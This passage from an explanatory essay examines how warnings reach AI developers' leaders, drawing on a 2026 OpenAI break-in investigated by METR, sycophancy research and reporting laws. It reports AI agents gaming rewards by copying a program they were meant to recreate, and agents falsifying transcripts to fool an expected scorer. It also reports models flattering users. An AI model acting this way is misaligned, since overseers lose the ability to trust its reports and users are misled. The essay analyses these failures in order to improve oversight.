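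If several developers failed to notice such attacks, devotion to Altman can't be the main reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told the Times that OpenAI had very bad security and sloppy training, but that the others were not much better. This comparison doesn't rule out loyalty, because employees of all these companies have similar reasons to want their next model to succeed.

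Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-in like the one at Medicare. That is better than not having looked, but the inquiry had only Anthropic's word for what it found in its own records. Public accounts also give much less detail about who inside Anthropic, Google or Meta knew of a problem, and when, than they do for OpenAI. OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because it has published more and because more of its employees have talked.

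### When the subordinate is an AI system

Much of what the head of an AI developer learns now passes through AI systems. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day using its own models to search around 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. METR's three investigators had too much to read, so they delegated a lot of it to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

Training can have the same effect on an AI system as the bonus in Prendergast's model, even though the system has no career to protect. In one common method, people or a program score the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the people scoring prefer answers that agree with them, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people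 sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed their mistake to a correct one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly. Newer models may flatter less, but the effect on users resembles what Park and colleagues found among flattered chief executives.

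In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. Here too, their superiors gave more weight to favorable figures, and OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked it. Those figures partly measured how much users enjoyed the flattery.

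AI agents can also misreport their own work. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and received a reward for success. This kind of training teaches a model to produce whatever the scorer accepts.

During the July tests, each agent had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in succeeded. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and some managed to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsification, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. At that rate, about 90 of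 its roughly 1,300 transcripts would contain some falsification. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool. The agents had misjudged their superior, as had the Iraqi factory managers who obstructed inspectors after Saddam had decided to cooperate.

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, describes a larger danger. An autocrat may hope to learn from AI what his frightened officials won't tell him, since it can process millions of messages and has no reason to fear him. But the system learns from data that his rule has already distorted, and if he acts on its conclusions, he distorts later data further.

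Suppose that 60 out of 100 people in a province are unhappy with the government. Out of fear, 30 of them write nothing online and 20 write praise. The other 10 complain. The 40 contented people all write praise. A system that counts messages will find 60 favourable ones out of 70 and report that 86% of the province is satisfied, when the true figure is 40%. The ruler concludes that the complaints come from a few troublemakers and arrests them, so the next count shows 100% satisfaction.

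Farrell, Newman and Wallace were writing about states, but something similar could happen in a company. A chief executive might ask the company's own model whether the new safeguards are good enough, in words that show he hopes they are. If its answer is yes, and three departments that used the same model to write their assessments agree, those four favourable opinions may be worth no more than one, like those of the five intelligence services with one patron. There is no public case of this leading the head of an AI developer into a bad decision, so for now it is a risk and doesn't explain anything that went wrong in 2026.

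### Who can report, and to whom

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for going to their superiors, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. A warning can therefore reach the board without passing through the chief executive.

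The law covers only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. An employee who knew about the Medicare break-in would have struggled to argue that it came close to that threshold.

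OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that it has internal channels for safety concerns. The company also has a Safety Advisory Group of its own safety leaders, who advise its management, and a board committee on safety and security. Each of these channels depends on somebody different:

| | Who chooses them | What they see | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees under SB 53 | The developer | What their jobs show them | Superiors, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
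| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Models' abilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leaders |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Safety and security practices | The board |
| METR's team in 2026 | METR, at OpenAI's invitation | Records from dates that OpenAI set | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice trouble earlier than METR, whose team arrived 16 days after the attack ended. But if the company picks them, can send them away and has to approve what they publish, they will be in much the same position as METR. According to The Decoder, METR listed after the attack what a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, the chance to run the models involved and interviews with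 staff. The interviews would be the most useful of these for finding out who knew.

At the end of that month, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor needs to be able to report a failure to someone the chief executive doesn't control, because the chief executive can ignore the report. A board committee can ask questions, but it needs to know what to ask about. OpenAI's directors couldn't ask about ChatGPT before its release in 2022 because they didn't know it was coming.

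A legal duty to report takes the decision away from people who would rather wait. No American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), and the company refused to answer when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of others like the attack on Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days to report the worst. A 15-day limit starting on 11 August would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in 15 days before it sent its email. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the European rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

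### What a leader can do

The head of an AI developer who wants to hear bad news sooner could start with these steps:

- Make stopping the default. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alarm was serious enough to stop a test. Under its new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Since much of the attack took only 13 hours, waiting for a meeting the next day would have been too late.
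- Send safety warnings to someone who is not responsible for the release date. The executives who received the two employees' emails had a schedule to keep. A copy to the board's safety committee would have given the warning a second reader.
- Find the people who were right and let their colleagues see what happens to them. At OpenAI these would include the team that noticed the message board in May and the two employees who asked for better monitoring. Saddam's generals kept quiet partly because they could not predict what honesty would cost them.
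- Report incidents by a fixed deadline that runs from discovery, with whatever facts are available. OpenAI spent 30 days checking the Medicare break-in, and Kwon later said it was "better to inform, even with partial information".
- Let outside investigators choose the dates they examine, interview staff about who knew what, and publish without permission, except where a detail would help an attacker. METR could do none of these things freely.
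- Let departing employees keep the shares they have earned, whatever they say afterwards, and read the contracts to make sure.
- Ask for an assessment before giving an opinion, whether of a person or of an AI model. With a model it costs almost nothing to ask again while pretending to hold the opposite view. If the answer changes with the opinion, it is worth very little.
- Keep a record of what AI agents do in a place they can't alter, and have people compare a sample of it with the agents' own reports. The falsified transcripts in METR's sample would have misled anyone who relied on them alone.
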